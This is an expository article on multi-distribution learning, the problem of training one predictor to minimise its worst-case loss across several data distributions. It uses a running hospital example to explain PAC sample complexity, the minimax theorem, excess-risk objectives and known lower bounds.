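# Multi-distribution learning: minimising the worst-case loss across several data distributions

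## The learning problem and its terms

Multi-distribution learning is a problem in statistical learning theory, the field that studies how much data a prediction task requires. A learning algorithm, or learner, draws examples from several data sources and must produce one predictor for all of them. The predictor is judged by its performance on the source where it does worst.

*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of k hospitals that want to predict a disease using the same classifier. Their patient populations differ in race or in social and economic background. A classifier that works at 49 out of 50 hospitals but fails at the last one does not solve their problem, however few patients that hospital has. The theory concerns how many patient records the hospitals must collect in total.

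### Learning from one hospital

With a single hospital, this is the standard learning problem. Each patient is a pair (x, y), where x is what the hospital can observe (a scan, some blood values) and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Each pair is an independent draw from an unknown probability distribution D. A hypothesis h is a function that predicts y from x. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions under consideration, for instance all neural networks with a fixed architecture. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label y. The usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss L(h) is then the fraction of future patients that h misclassifies.

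The learner cannot compute L(h) directly because D is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead computes each hypothesis's average loss on the collected sample and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest. Whether this works depends on the size of the sample and on how flexible H is. If H can fit every possible labelling of the sample, a perfect fit gives no information about how well the chosen hypothesis will predict for the next patient.

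The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane, with 1 on one side and 0 on the other, shatter any three non-collinear points but no set of four points, so d = 3. The class of risk scores that compare a weighted sum of 99 measurements with a cut-off has d = 100.

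Leslie Valiant introduced the standard criterion of success, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. It has two parameters, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. In the version given in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015), the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier whose error rate is at most ε, for every data distribution and every target function in the class. The criterion allows for failure because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance; a hospital, for example, might see no severe cases all month. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some algorithm meets the criterion, and it is finite exactly when d is finite.

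Hanneke's definition assumes that some function in H labels every patient correctly, which learning theorists call the realizable case. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner has to come within ε of the lowest error rate achievable in H. Agnostic problems arise when patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses, or when the scan determines the diagnosis but by a rule too complicated for H to contain. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second situation with medical imaging in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*.

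Theorists have settled the sample complexity of both cases up to constant factors, as Ben-David and colleagues recount:

- realizable: Θ((d + log(1/δ)) / ε)
- agnostic: Θ((d + log(1/δ)) / ε²)

O denotes an upper bound, Ω a lower bound, and Θ upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. A tilde over any of them (Õ, Ω̃, Θ̃) means that the expression also omits logarithmic factors.

The required sample size scales with 1/ε in the realizable case because a single mistake rules out a hypothesis. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε makes no mistakes on n patients with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is tiny once n is several times 1/ε. In the agnostic case every hypothesis may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. An error rate estimated from n patients is typically off by about 1/√n, so reducing this estimation error to ε takes about 1/ε² patients. Halving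 ε therefore doubles the data needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case.

ERM attains the agnostic rate. In the realizable case it can need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. Hanneke's algorithm avoids this factor by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample.

### The worst-case objective

Now let there be k hospitals with distributions D_1, ..., D_k, and write L_i(h) for the expected loss of h on D_i. The learner must return a predictor ĥ that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

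max_i L_i(ĥ) ≤ min_{h ∈ H} max_i L_i(h) + ε.

The left-hand side is the worst-case loss of ĥ, meaning its error at the hospital where it does worst. On the right-hand side, the benchmark OPT is the smallest worst-case loss of any hypothesis in H, where the worst hospital can differ from one hypothesis to another. A predictor that satisfies the inequality is ε-optimal.

Suppose there are two hospitals and three networks to choose from:

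| | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Network B | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Network C | 14% | 13% | 14% |

Here OPT is 14%. With ε = 0.05, a predictor is ε-optimal if it errs on at most 19% of patients at each hospital, so C qualifies and A and B do not. The benchmark is the best compromise in H, so an ε-optimal predictor need not bring any particular hospital near its own best error rate, such as the 4% that Hospital 1 could have had on its own. If one hospital's scans are so poor that no hypothesis gets below 30% error there, OPT is at least 30%, and a predictor can be ε-optimal while erring that often at every other hospital too.

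With several hospitals, "realizable" means that a single hypothesis makes no errors at any of them, so OPT = 0. A separate perfect hypothesis for each hospital is not enough. In the agnostic case, OPT can take any value.

The objective also covers mixtures of the k distributions. A sample from the mixture with weights w_1, ..., w_k is drawn by picking D_i with probability w_i and then sampling from it, so the expected loss of h on the mixture is the weighted average Σ w_i L_i(h). This average cannot exceed the largest L_i(h), and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst hospital. The maximum over all mixtures therefore equals the maximum over the k distributions, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A new clinic whose patients are an unknown mixture of the k populations gets the same guarantee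 as the hospitals that took part. Pooling all the records and minimising the average loss is a different objective, because it fixes one mixture in advance.

### Where the problem came from

Three lines of research arrived at this objective separately, for different reasons. Blum and colleagues asked how much more data k parties need to learn one concept together than a single party needs alone, and called the ratio the overhead. They worked mainly in the realizable case. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which a central server trains a model on data held by many clients, such as mobile phones. They objected that nobody had specified which population the model was for, and proposed to train it for the least favourable mixture of client distributions. Sagawa and colleagues worked in deep learning, where their networks had high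 average accuracy but failed on atypical groups, such as photographs of waterbirds against a land background. They trained on the worst group's loss, a method known as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) brought the three lines together under the name multi-distribution learning, and *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) credits it with introducing the setting.

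### How the learner obtains its data

The learner can access the distributions only through examples. Awasthi and colleagues formalise this with an example oracle for each distribution. At every step, the learner chooses an index i and receives one fresh labelled example from D_i, independent of the earlier ones. Its choice of i may depend on everything it has seen so far. For example, if the current model keeps failing on patients from hospital 7, the learner can draw its next example from hospital 7. It can also sample from any mixture by choosing i at random with the desired weights. After its last request, it returns ĥ.

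The sample complexity in this model is the total number of requests, summed over all k distributions, that suffices for an ε-optimal predictor. Every example counts equally, whether it comes from a small rural clinic or a large teaching hospital, and whether the learner trains on it or only uses it to check a candidate predictor. Computing time is not counted, and returning to the same hospital adds nothing to the total beyond the new records requested. Equal weighting is a simplification that may not hold for real hospitals, but it makes the totals easy to compare.

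This way of collecting data is called adaptive, or on-demand, sampling. Mohri and colleagues instead assumed that the learner receives one sample from each client and does not choose its size. Haghtalab and colleagues give two reasons for sampling on demand. Some distributions are harder to learn than others and need more examples, and where distributions overlap, data from one may make data from another unnecessary. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) add in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that nobody knows before learning begins how hard each distribution will be, so a budget fixed in advance tends to waste examples. On-demand sampling suits hospitals that can label new scans on request, but not a researcher who has only an existing archive.

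### What the learner may return

The sample complexity also depends on whether ĥ must belong to H. A proper learner must return a member of H. In the hospital case, this means that every site installs the same network of the agreed architecture. An improper learner may return something outside H, such as a rule that diagnoses by majority vote of five networks. There may be no single network of that architecture that gives the same diagnoses as the vote. Hanneke's majority vote is also improper.

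A randomised hypothesis is a probability distribution π over H. For each patient, the hospital's software draws a network according to π and uses its prediction. The loss at hospital i is the expected loss over that draw, which is the average of L_i(h) weighted by π. If the software chooses between networks A and B from the table above by tossing a fair coin for each patient, it errs on 12% of patients at both hospitals, compared with 14% for network C. Randomisation can therefore beat the best single hypothesis, but the benchmark in the objective is still OPT, which is defined over single hypotheses only.

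In personalised learning the learner may return k hypotheses, one for each distribution. Blum and colleagues give the example of department store branches that pool their sales data to learn what to stock but need not stock the same things. Because the data are shared, this differs from learning k separate tasks. Without personalisation the predictor's only input is x. Sagawa and colleagues state this explicitly for their groups, which are recorded in the training data but not given to the model at test time.

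### A running example

Take k = 50 hospitals, a class of VC dimension d = 100 and an accuracy of ε = 0.05, and ignore constants and logarithms, the dependence on δ included. The one-distribution rates then give these baselines:

| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | d/ε = 2,000 | d/ε² = 40,000 |
| Fifty hospitals, each learned separately | dk/ε = 100,000 | dk/ε² = 2,000,000 |

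These figures are meant for comparison with one another and would be a poor guide to planning a study. For example, where d/ε gives 2,000, the classical lower bound involving d, which Hanneke quotes as (d − 1)/(32ε), is only 62.

The approach in the bottom row produces a single shared predictor, even though the learner samples each hospital separately. With 40,000 records from each hospital, every hypothesis has an average loss on each sample that is close to its true loss at that hospital, for all fifty hospitals at once. The learner can then choose the hypothesis whose largest average loss across the fifty samples is smallest. In the realizable case, any hypothesis that fits all 100,000 records will do. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, each hospital's sample has to succeed with probability 1 − δ/50, which adds only a logarithmic term to the sample size. By Blum and colleagues'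 definition, this approach has an overhead of 50.

In general, no learner can succeed with fewer records than the top row gives, because the fifty hospitals might all have the same patient population, and the task would then be the ordinary one-hospital problem. The number of records needed in the running example is therefore between 40,000 and 2,000,000 in the agnostic case, and between 2,000 and 100,000 in the realizable case.

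## Why a low average loss does not give a low worst-case loss

The simplest way to train one model for fifty hospitals is to pool their records and run ERM on them. The pooled records are a sample from a mixture in which the weight w_i is the share of records that hospital i supplied. As the number of records grows, the average loss of each hypothesis h approaches Σ w_i L_i(h), and ERM settles on the hypothesis with the smallest weighted average. More records make the estimate of that average more precise, but the hypothesis that minimises it may still be a poor choice for minimising the largest L_i(h).

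Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group whose class boundaries differ. When they minimised the average error, the classifier was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. When they used the same linear model but minimised the larger of the two groups' errors, it was right on 83% and 82%. But if the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, the second classifier makes more mistakes in total than the first.

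### Three hypotheses and two distributions

A smaller example shows that unequal group sizes are not the only cause of the problem. In this example, H contains three hypotheses, and 90% of the data comes from D_1.

| Hypothesis | Loss on D_1 | Loss on D_2 | Average, 90% from D_1 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

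ERM picks hypothesis a, whose average loss of 0.09 is far below that of b. But OPT is 0.30, and only b attains it. With ε = 0.05, neither a nor c is ε-optimal. ERM might pick b by chance on a very small sample, but more data from this mixture makes it more likely to pick a.

The obvious remedy is to change the weights. If D_1 has weight w and D_2 has weight 1 − w, the averages are

- a: 0.05w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 − 0.4w
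- b: 0.30
- c: 0.45w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.4w

The average losses of a and c add up to 0.50 whatever w is, so one of them is always at most 0.25. Hypothesis b always has an average loss of 0.30, so no reweighting of the data makes ERM choose it, even though it has the lowest worst-case loss of any single hypothesis.

As with networks A and B, randomising lowers the worst-case loss. Choosing between a and c with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.25 on both distributions, which is lower than the worst-case loss of any single hypothesis in H.

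The reason is visible in a plot where each hypothesis is a point, with its loss on D_1 on the horizontal axis and its loss on D_2 on the vertical axis. The weights fix the slope of a line, and minimising the weighted average means sliding that line outwards from the origin until it touches a point. The randomised hypotheses that mix a and c fill the segment between those two points. As seen from the origin, b lies behind this segment, so the line always reaches a or c first. If b were at (0.24, 0.24), it would lie in front of the segment and ERM could find it, but only for w between 0.475 and 0.525.

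### The minimax theorem

Recall that the largest loss of a hypothesis over all mixtures equals its largest loss over the k distributions:

max_i L_i(h) = max_w Σ w_i L_i(h),

where w ranges over all nonnegative weights that sum to one. The benchmark can therefore be written as

OPT = min_{h ∈ H} max_w Σ w_i L_i(h).

Here the weights are chosen in response to the hypothesis. Training on a mixture reverses this order, since the weights are fixed before ERM finds the best hypothesis for them. On the hardest mixture, the best hypothesis has a mixture loss of max_w min_h Σ w_i L_i(h). This never exceeds OPT, because a hypothesis chosen after the weights can suit them. In the example it is 0.25, at w = 1/2, while OPT is 0.30.

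Randomised hypotheses close this gap. Write L_i(π) for the expected loss on D_i of a hypothesis drawn from π. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives

min_π max_i L_i(π) = max_w min_{h ∈ H} Σ w_i L_i(h)

when H is finite. For an infinite class with bounded losses the same equation holds with an infimum in place of each minimum.

For any π and any w, the largest L_i(π) is at least the weighted average Σ w_i L_i(π), which is at least the weighted average loss of the best single hypothesis under w. So the left-hand side is at least as large as the right-hand side, which is one half of the proof.

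For the other half, let v be the left-hand side. The vectors of losses (L_1(π), ..., L_k(π)) that randomised hypotheses can produce form a convex set. The region where every coordinate is below v is also convex and does not intersect this set, so some hyperplane separates the two. The region is unbounded below in every coordinate, so the hyperplane's coefficients must be nonnegative. Scaling them to sum to one gives mixture weights under which every hypothesis has an average loss of at least v.

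The theorem can also be read as a zero-sum game in which a learner chooses hypotheses and an adversary chooses distributions. Awasthi and colleagues note that if both sides play within ε of an equilibrium, the learner's randomised choice is 2ε-optimal. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), most earlier agnostic algorithms work by simulating this game.

Finding the hardest weights and running ERM once on that mixture is not enough to minimise the worst-case loss. In the example, those weights are one half each, and a and c tie with an average loss of 0.25. ERM returns whichever happens to have the lower loss on the sample, and either one has a worst-case loss of 0.45. The best randomised hypothesis also minimises the average loss on this mixture, but knowing the weights is not enough to work out how to combine a and c.

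The gap between average and worst-case loss can approach 1 as the number of distributions grows. In an example from *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024), each distribution D_i always produces the same case x_i with the same label, and hypothesis h_i is wrong on x_i and right on all the others. With k = 50, the hardest mixture is the uniform one, and every h_i has an average loss of 0.02 on it. But h_i is always wrong on D_i, so its worst-case loss is 1. Picking one of the fifty hypotheses uniformly at random for each case lowers the expected loss to 0.02 on every distribution. A learner that must return one fixed predictor cannot use this method directly, so for some problems it needs far more data or computation.

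### When averaging is enough

Pooling does work if a single hypothesis h* is the best in H on every distribution. Every hypothesis h then has a nonnegative excess loss L_i(h) − L_i(h*) on each D_i. If all the mixture weights are positive, the weighted average of these excesses is zero only if each one is zero. With unlimited data, ERM on any such mixture therefore finds a hypothesis that is best on every distribution. Hospitals whose patients differ in age but show the same signs of the disease might come close to this case.

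With limited data the weights matter again, even in the realizable case, where h* makes no errors at all. Suppose each hospital supplies the same number of records. Losses are nonnegative, so the largest of them is at most their sum:

max_i L_i(h) ≤ Σ L_i(h) = k × (average of the L_i(h)).

An average error of at most ε/k on the pooled data is therefore enough for an error of at most ε at every hospital. Replacing ε with ε/k in the one-distribution rate d/ε gives about dk/ε samples. In the running example, ERM needs an average error of 0.001, which takes 100,000 records, the same number as learning each hospital separately.

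The factor k in the inequality cannot be reduced in general, because the fifty hypotheses of Larsen and colleagues have an average loss of 1/k and a maximum loss of 1. When the distributions contribute unequal shares of the data, the factor for distribution i is 1/w_i, where w_i is its share. A clinic that supplies 1% of the records may therefore have an error a hundred times the average.

Blum and colleagues prove that, for some classes, pooling does need as much data as this inequality suggests, up to a constant factor. In their construction, with the numbers of the running example, each hospital has 100 rare scans that occur nowhere else, each with probability 0.001. The other 90% of its patients have one common scan, the same at all hospitals. The correct label is always 0, and H contains every function that assigns the label 1 to at most 100 of the rare scans. If the data include fewer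 than 50 of one hospital's rare scans, some hypothesis fits all the records but mislabels that hospital's unseen rare scans, so its error there is above 0.05. Its average error over the fifty hospitals is at most 0.002. To rule out such hypotheses at every hospital, the learner needs about 500 records from each, or 25,000 in total. The total grows as dk/ε.

Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, likewise put the overhead of drawing equally many samples from each hospital and training one pooled model at order k or more for many classes. Their algorithm repeatedly tests the hospitals and shifts weight to those where the current classifier fails, which reduces the overhead to about log k when k is at most of order d. The algorithm relies on a weaker property of averages that requires far fewer samples to use. If the average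 error is at most ε/4, then at least half of the hospitals have an error of at most ε/2, and the learner can concentrate on the rest.

None of this carries over to the general agnostic case, where the average loss does not approach zero, so k times the average is usually a useless bound. Estimating the average to within ε/k does not help either, because ERM would still return hypothesis a in the three-hypothesis example. It would also take about dk²/ε² samples, or 100 million in the running example.

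Convex losses are an intermediate case, in which minimising the average loss on some mixture of the distributions also minimises the worst-case loss, but the learner has to know which mixture. Suppose the learner predicts a number θ under squared loss, and D_1 always yields 0 while D_2 always yields 1. The loss is θ² on D_1 and (1 − θ)² on D_2, so θ = 1 − w minimises the average loss on a mixture with weight w on D_1. If 90% of the data comes from D_1, this prediction is 0.1, and its worst-case loss is 0.81. Equal weights give a prediction of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 on both distributions and is the best worst-case choice. The learner does not need to randomise when the loss is convex, because averaging two predictions is never worse than choosing between them at random.

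Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a general version for models with differentiable losses. At every solution of the worst-case problem, the average loss on some mixture has zero gradient. If the losses are convex, the solution also minimises that average. Without convexity, it may even be a maximum. Their counterexample uses the losses tanh(1 + θ) and tanh(1 − θ), plus a tiny quadratic term. The worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 0, where both losses are 0.76. Moving to θ = 2 lowers the average on the even mixture to 0.12 but raises the larger loss to almost 1, so training on that mixture leads away from the worst-case solution. The zero-one loss is not convex either, and hypothesis b has the same problem as θ = 0.

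### Noisy distributions and excess loss

The main objection to the worst-case objective is that when every hypothesis does badly on one distribution, such as the hospital with poor scans, it may not distinguish between hypotheses that perform very differently on the others. Suppose no hypothesis gets below a loss of 0.40 at hospital 1, and OPT is also 0.40. A network that errs on 40% of patients at all fifty hospitals then has the same worst-case loss as one that errs on 40% at hospital 1 and 2% everywhere else, although almost everyone would prefer the second network.

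It can also rank the worse model first, as Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show. In their example, D_1 always yields 0.1 and D_2 yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner has to choose between two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, under squared loss:

| Prediction | Loss on D_1 | Loss on D_2 | Worst-case loss | Largest excess |
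|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Because D_2 is noisy, every prediction has a loss of at least 0.25 on it. Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on D_2 by 0.03 but raises it on the clean distribution by 0.21. Słowik and Bottou describe the same effect for a group whose images come from bad cameras. Improving results slightly for that group can make them much worse for all the others.

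Agarwal and Zhang's reply is to subtract from each loss the best that any hypothesis achieves on that distribution alone. With L_i* = min_{h' ∈ H} L_i(h'), the objective becomes

min_{h ∈ H} max_i [L_i(h) − L_i*].

They call the difference in brackets the regret and the method minimax regret optimisation. In online learning, "regret" compares a sequence of choices with the best fixed one, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, use the term "excess risk" instead. In the table above, L_1* is 0.04 and L_2* is 0.26, and minimising the largest excess risk selects 0.3. In the three-hypothesis example, both distributions have the same best loss, 0.05, so subtracting it leaves b as the best single choice.

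Even when the distributions are fully known, minimising the average loss, the worst-case loss and the largest excess over each distribution's own best loss can give three different solutions. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The example has two distributions and allows only one direction. The best direction for each distribution alone captures 90% of the variance of the first and 60% of the second. The pooled solution, which minimises the average loss, captures 90% of the first and none of the second. Maximising the smaller share captures 36% of each. Minimising the largest shortfall from the best shares captures 54% and 24%, which leaves both distributions 36 percentage points short.

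The new objective also has a drawback, because the learner does not know L_i* and has to estimate it. The direct way is to learn each distribution separately, which Słowik and Bottou (2022) call "simple but costly". For a class of VC dimension d, this takes about dk/ε² samples, or 2,000,000 in the running example. Agarwal and Zhang's general bound gives the same order if each of the k distributions supplies an equal share of the data and d replaces the bound's measure of the complexity of H.

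For convex losses, the excess problem needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than the plain worst-case problem. Zhang, Bai and colleagues minimise the loss on each distribution, estimate that minimum, and then solve the excess problem, using the same number of samples for each stage. The total is of order k log k/ε². This has no separate factor for the VC dimension because they assume bounds on the size of the parameter domain and the gradients.

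VC classes require more samples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove a lower bound for learners that must come within ε of each distribution's own unknown best error. The bound contains a term of order k√d/ε, which is 10,000 samples in the running example. It applies even when one classifier is best on every distribution and the learner may return a different hypothesis for each. The plain worst-case objective needs only about (d + k)/ε² samples in the agnostic case. For d = k = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 8 million samples, while the k√d/ε term alone is 20 million, so no algorithm for the excess objective can match the plain rate in general.

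For squared loss and a convex class, Agarwal and Zhang show that the error due to limited data shrinks as 1/n for the excess objective, where n is the sample size. For the worst-case loss, they give an example in which the error shrinks no faster than about 1/√n. The excess objective has the faster rate because much of the noise in a loss estimate cancels when the learner compares two hypotheses on the same data.

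A harder question is whether the excess is the right thing to equalise. Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case where it seems not to be:

| Hypothesis | Loss on D_1 | Loss on D_2 | Worst-case loss | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f_2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f_3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest excess selects f_2, although f_3 is far better on D_2 and only 0.01 worse on D_1. This happens because f_1 has zero loss on D_1, so excess there is measured against a loss that no acceptable hypothesis comes near. If H did not contain f_1, the largest excess of f_3 would be 0.01 and f_3 would be selected. The choice between f_2 and f_3 therefore depends on f_1, which nobody would deploy. Worst-case loss avoids this problem because a hypothesis's worst-case loss does not depend on what else is in H.

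Słowik and Bottou (2021) treat the choice as one of calibration, minimising the largest value of L_i(h) − r_i, where r_i is a constant for each distribution. Setting every r_i to zero gives the worst-case loss, and setting r_i = L_i* gives the largest excess. Pooled training also corresponds to a choice of constants. In the three-hypothesis example, a is the solution for r = (0.05, 0.45), so anyone who trains on the 90/10 mixture has in effect accepted a 45% error rate on D_2. Choosing the constants means deciding which differences between groups are acceptable, which is not a mathematical question.

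Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to first find the best achievable loss for each group and ask whether it is acceptable. If a model trained for hospital 1 alone cannot get below 0.40 there, no shared model from the same class will either, whichever objective the developers choose. Before choosing one, they should find out whether the high loss comes from too little data, an unsuitable model or poor scans.

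## How many samples any learner needs

In the agnostic running example, the number of records needed lies between 40,000 and 2,000,000. Theorists raise the lower end by constructing hard instances, which are sets of k distributions on which every learner fails if it draws too few examples. The resulting bound applies to every algorithm, but a learner may need fewer examples on easier sets of distributions.

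Most of the hard instances below are built from one problem, in which the learner must determine whether a coin comes up heads with probability 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε (0.60 or 0.40 for ε = 0.05). This takes about 1/ε² tosses, as does estimating an error rate to within ε.

### Identical distributions

When all fifty hospitals have the same patient population, the task is ordinary agnostic learning, which takes about d/ε² records. We can see why by taking 100 scans that H shatters and making them equally common. For each scan, 60% of the patients have one diagnosis and 40% have the other. We choose the more common diagnosis at random, independently for each scan.

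Some hypothesis in H assigns the more common diagnosis to every scan, so OPT is 0.40. A predictor that assigns the rarer diagnosis to a fraction q of the scans has an error of 0.40 + 0.20q, so it is ε-optimal only if q is at most 1/4. With far fewer than 1/ε² records per scan, the learner does little better than guessing, which gives q = 1/2. Records of one scan do not help with the others, so the learner needs on the order of d/ε² records in total, or 40,000 in the running example. The same calculation applies to randomised predictors if q is the average probability of predicting the rarer diagnosis.

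Such an instance exists for every class of VC dimension d.

### One question for each distribution

Now suppose each of the fifty hospitals has its own scan, taken from the same hundred. All patients at a hospital have the same scan, and again 60% of them have one diagnosis and 40% the other. OPT is still 0.40. A predictor that assigns the rarer diagnosis at even one hospital has an error of 0.60 there, so its worst-case loss is 0.60 however well it does elsewhere. Tossing a fair coin for those patients gives an error of 0.50, which is also too high. The learner therefore has to find the more common diagnosis at each hospital separately. This takes about 1/ε² records per hospital, for a total of about k/ε², or 20,000.

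This count leaves out a logarithm, which arises because the learner must answer all fifty questions correctly. When all hospitals had the same patients, it could be wrong about a quarter of the scans. Suppose it follows the majority diagnosis at each hospital. With 65 records from a hospital, the majority is misleading about 5% of the time, so the chance of fifty correct answers is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. To raise that chance to 95%, the risk at each hospital has to fall to about 0.1%, which takes about 230 records. In general, each risk has to be about δ/k. The risk falls exponentially with the number of records, so this takes about ln(k/δ)/ε² records per hospital and k ln(k/δ)/ε² in total.

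Adaptive sampling saves only a constant factor here. The learner could stop at each hospital as soon as one diagnosis leads the other by 18 records. This takes about 90 records on average, and the leading diagnosis is wrong about once in 1,500 times. But the required lead grows in proportion to ln(k/δ), so the average number of records does too.

If there are more hospitals than d, some must share a scan. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this case with a reduction from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Roughly, k/d hospitals share each scan, and the choice of label matters at no more than one of them. The learner has to test all k/d hospitals to find out whether the label matters at any of them and, if so, which label is right. But it gives only d answers, so each can have a δ/d chance of error, and the total is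 k ln(d/δ)/ε² samples.

The theorem that Haghtalab and colleagues prove combines these bounds. For ε and δ below 1/8, and for H the class of all functions on d points, every learner needs

Ω((d + k ln(min{d, k}/δ)) / ε²)

samples on some set of k distributions. The two terms add up because a learner that works on every set of distributions needs at least the larger of them, which is at least half their sum.

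Without the logarithm, the sum is 60,000 in the running example. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and including it would raise the 20,000 term to 138,000. The lower bound still leaves room for large savings in records. Each further hospital adds about 1/ε² = 400 records times the logarithm to the bound, whereas learning another hospital separately takes 40,000. Some extra samples per hospital are hard to avoid, since Hanashiro and colleagues find that, in a setting with label noise, even testing a finished classifier on k distributions can take order k/ε² samples.

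### Sample sizes fixed in advance

The bound is much higher for a learner that must decide how many records to request from each hospital before seeing any. The hard instance for such a learner has one hard distribution among many easy ones.

In a realizable example with 50 hospitals, every patient at 49 of them has the same common scan and is healthy. At the remaining hospital, 60% of patients have the common scan and 40% have one of 100 equally likely rare scans. Each rare scan has a fixed label, chosen at random beforehand. H contains every labelling of the rare scans, and all its hypotheses label the common scan healthy, so d = 100. The learner does not know which hospital has the rare scans.

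A learner can only guess the labels of rare scans that are missing from its data, and half of its guesses will be wrong. Its expected error at the hard hospital is therefore 0.20 times the share of rare scans that are missing. To reduce this error to 0.05, the learner has to see three quarters of the rare scans, which takes about 350 records from that hospital. In general, the number of records needed is of order d/ε.

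If the learner requests m records in total, at least one hospital supplies no more than m/k of them, and that hospital may be the hard one. To be safe, the learner has to request 350 records from each hospital, or 17,500 in total. Choosing the sample sizes at random does not help, because the hard hospital can be chosen at random too. The general bound is of order dk/ε, which is 100,000 in the running example, ignoring constants. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* calls this bound "folklore".

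An adaptive learner can begin with ten records from each hospital. The ten from the hard hospital include at least one rare scan with probability 99.4%. The learner then draws about 350 more records from that hospital alone, which brings the total to about 850. One preliminary round is enough because there are only two levels of difficulty, and instances with more levels require more rounds.

In the agnostic case, the hundred 60/40 scans replace the hard population, while the other 49 hospitals still have only healthy patients with the common scan. The learner needs about d/ε² records from the hard hospital. With fixed sample sizes, it must request that many from every hospital, so the total is of order dk/ε², or 2,000,000. An adaptive learner can find the hard hospital by looking at one record from each, so it needs about 40,050 in total.

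Awasthi and colleagues call the dk/ε² bound inevitable for data collected beforehand. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, because order dk/ε² samples are enough to learn each hospital separately, as Peng (2023) notes in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. So in the worst case, a learner with fixed sample sizes can improve on learning each hospital separately by at most logarithmic factors.

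In the realizable case, H would need VC dimension 5,000 for each of the fifty hospitals to have 100 rare scans of its own with independent random labels, a construction that might otherwise defeat adaptive learners too. H would have to contain all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ labellings of the 5,000 scans. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n ≥ d points. For d = 100 and n = 5,000 this is about 2⁷⁰⁹, so the labels at some hospitals restrict what the labels at others can be.

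In the agnostic case, hospitals can also disagree about the right label for the same scan. The learner then has to find a compromise, and the number of samples it needs depends on the kind of predictor it may return. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an adaptive learner needs order dk/ε² samples if it must return a single member of H.

### Whether d has to be multiplied by log k

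When randomised answers are allowed, adaptive algorithms come close to the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues achieve (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, so the upper and lower bounds still differ by logarithmic factors. Awasthi and colleagues conjectured that (d ln k + k ln(k/δ))/ε² samples suffice. They believed that the lower bound was missing a d ln k term, and posed as an open problem whether a term of that order is necessary.

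The question matters mainly when d is much larger than k. If k is at least d, the known term k ln d is already at least as large as d ln k (for d of 3 or more). The table compares the two expressions for fifty hospitals, leaving out 1/ε² and the dependence on δ:

| | Proved necessary: d + k ln k | Conjectured: d ln k + k ln k |
|---|---|---|
| d = 100 | 296 | 587 |
| d = 10,000 | 10,196 | 39,316 |

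For d = 10,000, going from one hospital to fifty raises the number of samples needed by about 2% if the lower figure is right, but almost quadruples it if the higher figure is right.

In 2018, Chen and colleagues published a proof that even the realizable case takes order d ln k/ε samples, but the proof contains a small error. Haghtalab and colleagues found the error, and confirmed it with Chen and colleagues, after developing an algorithm for finite classes that needs only about (log|H| + k log(k/δ))/ε² samples. When H consists of all functions on d points, log|H| is of order d, so for constant ε and δ this sample bound contradicts the 2018 lower bound.

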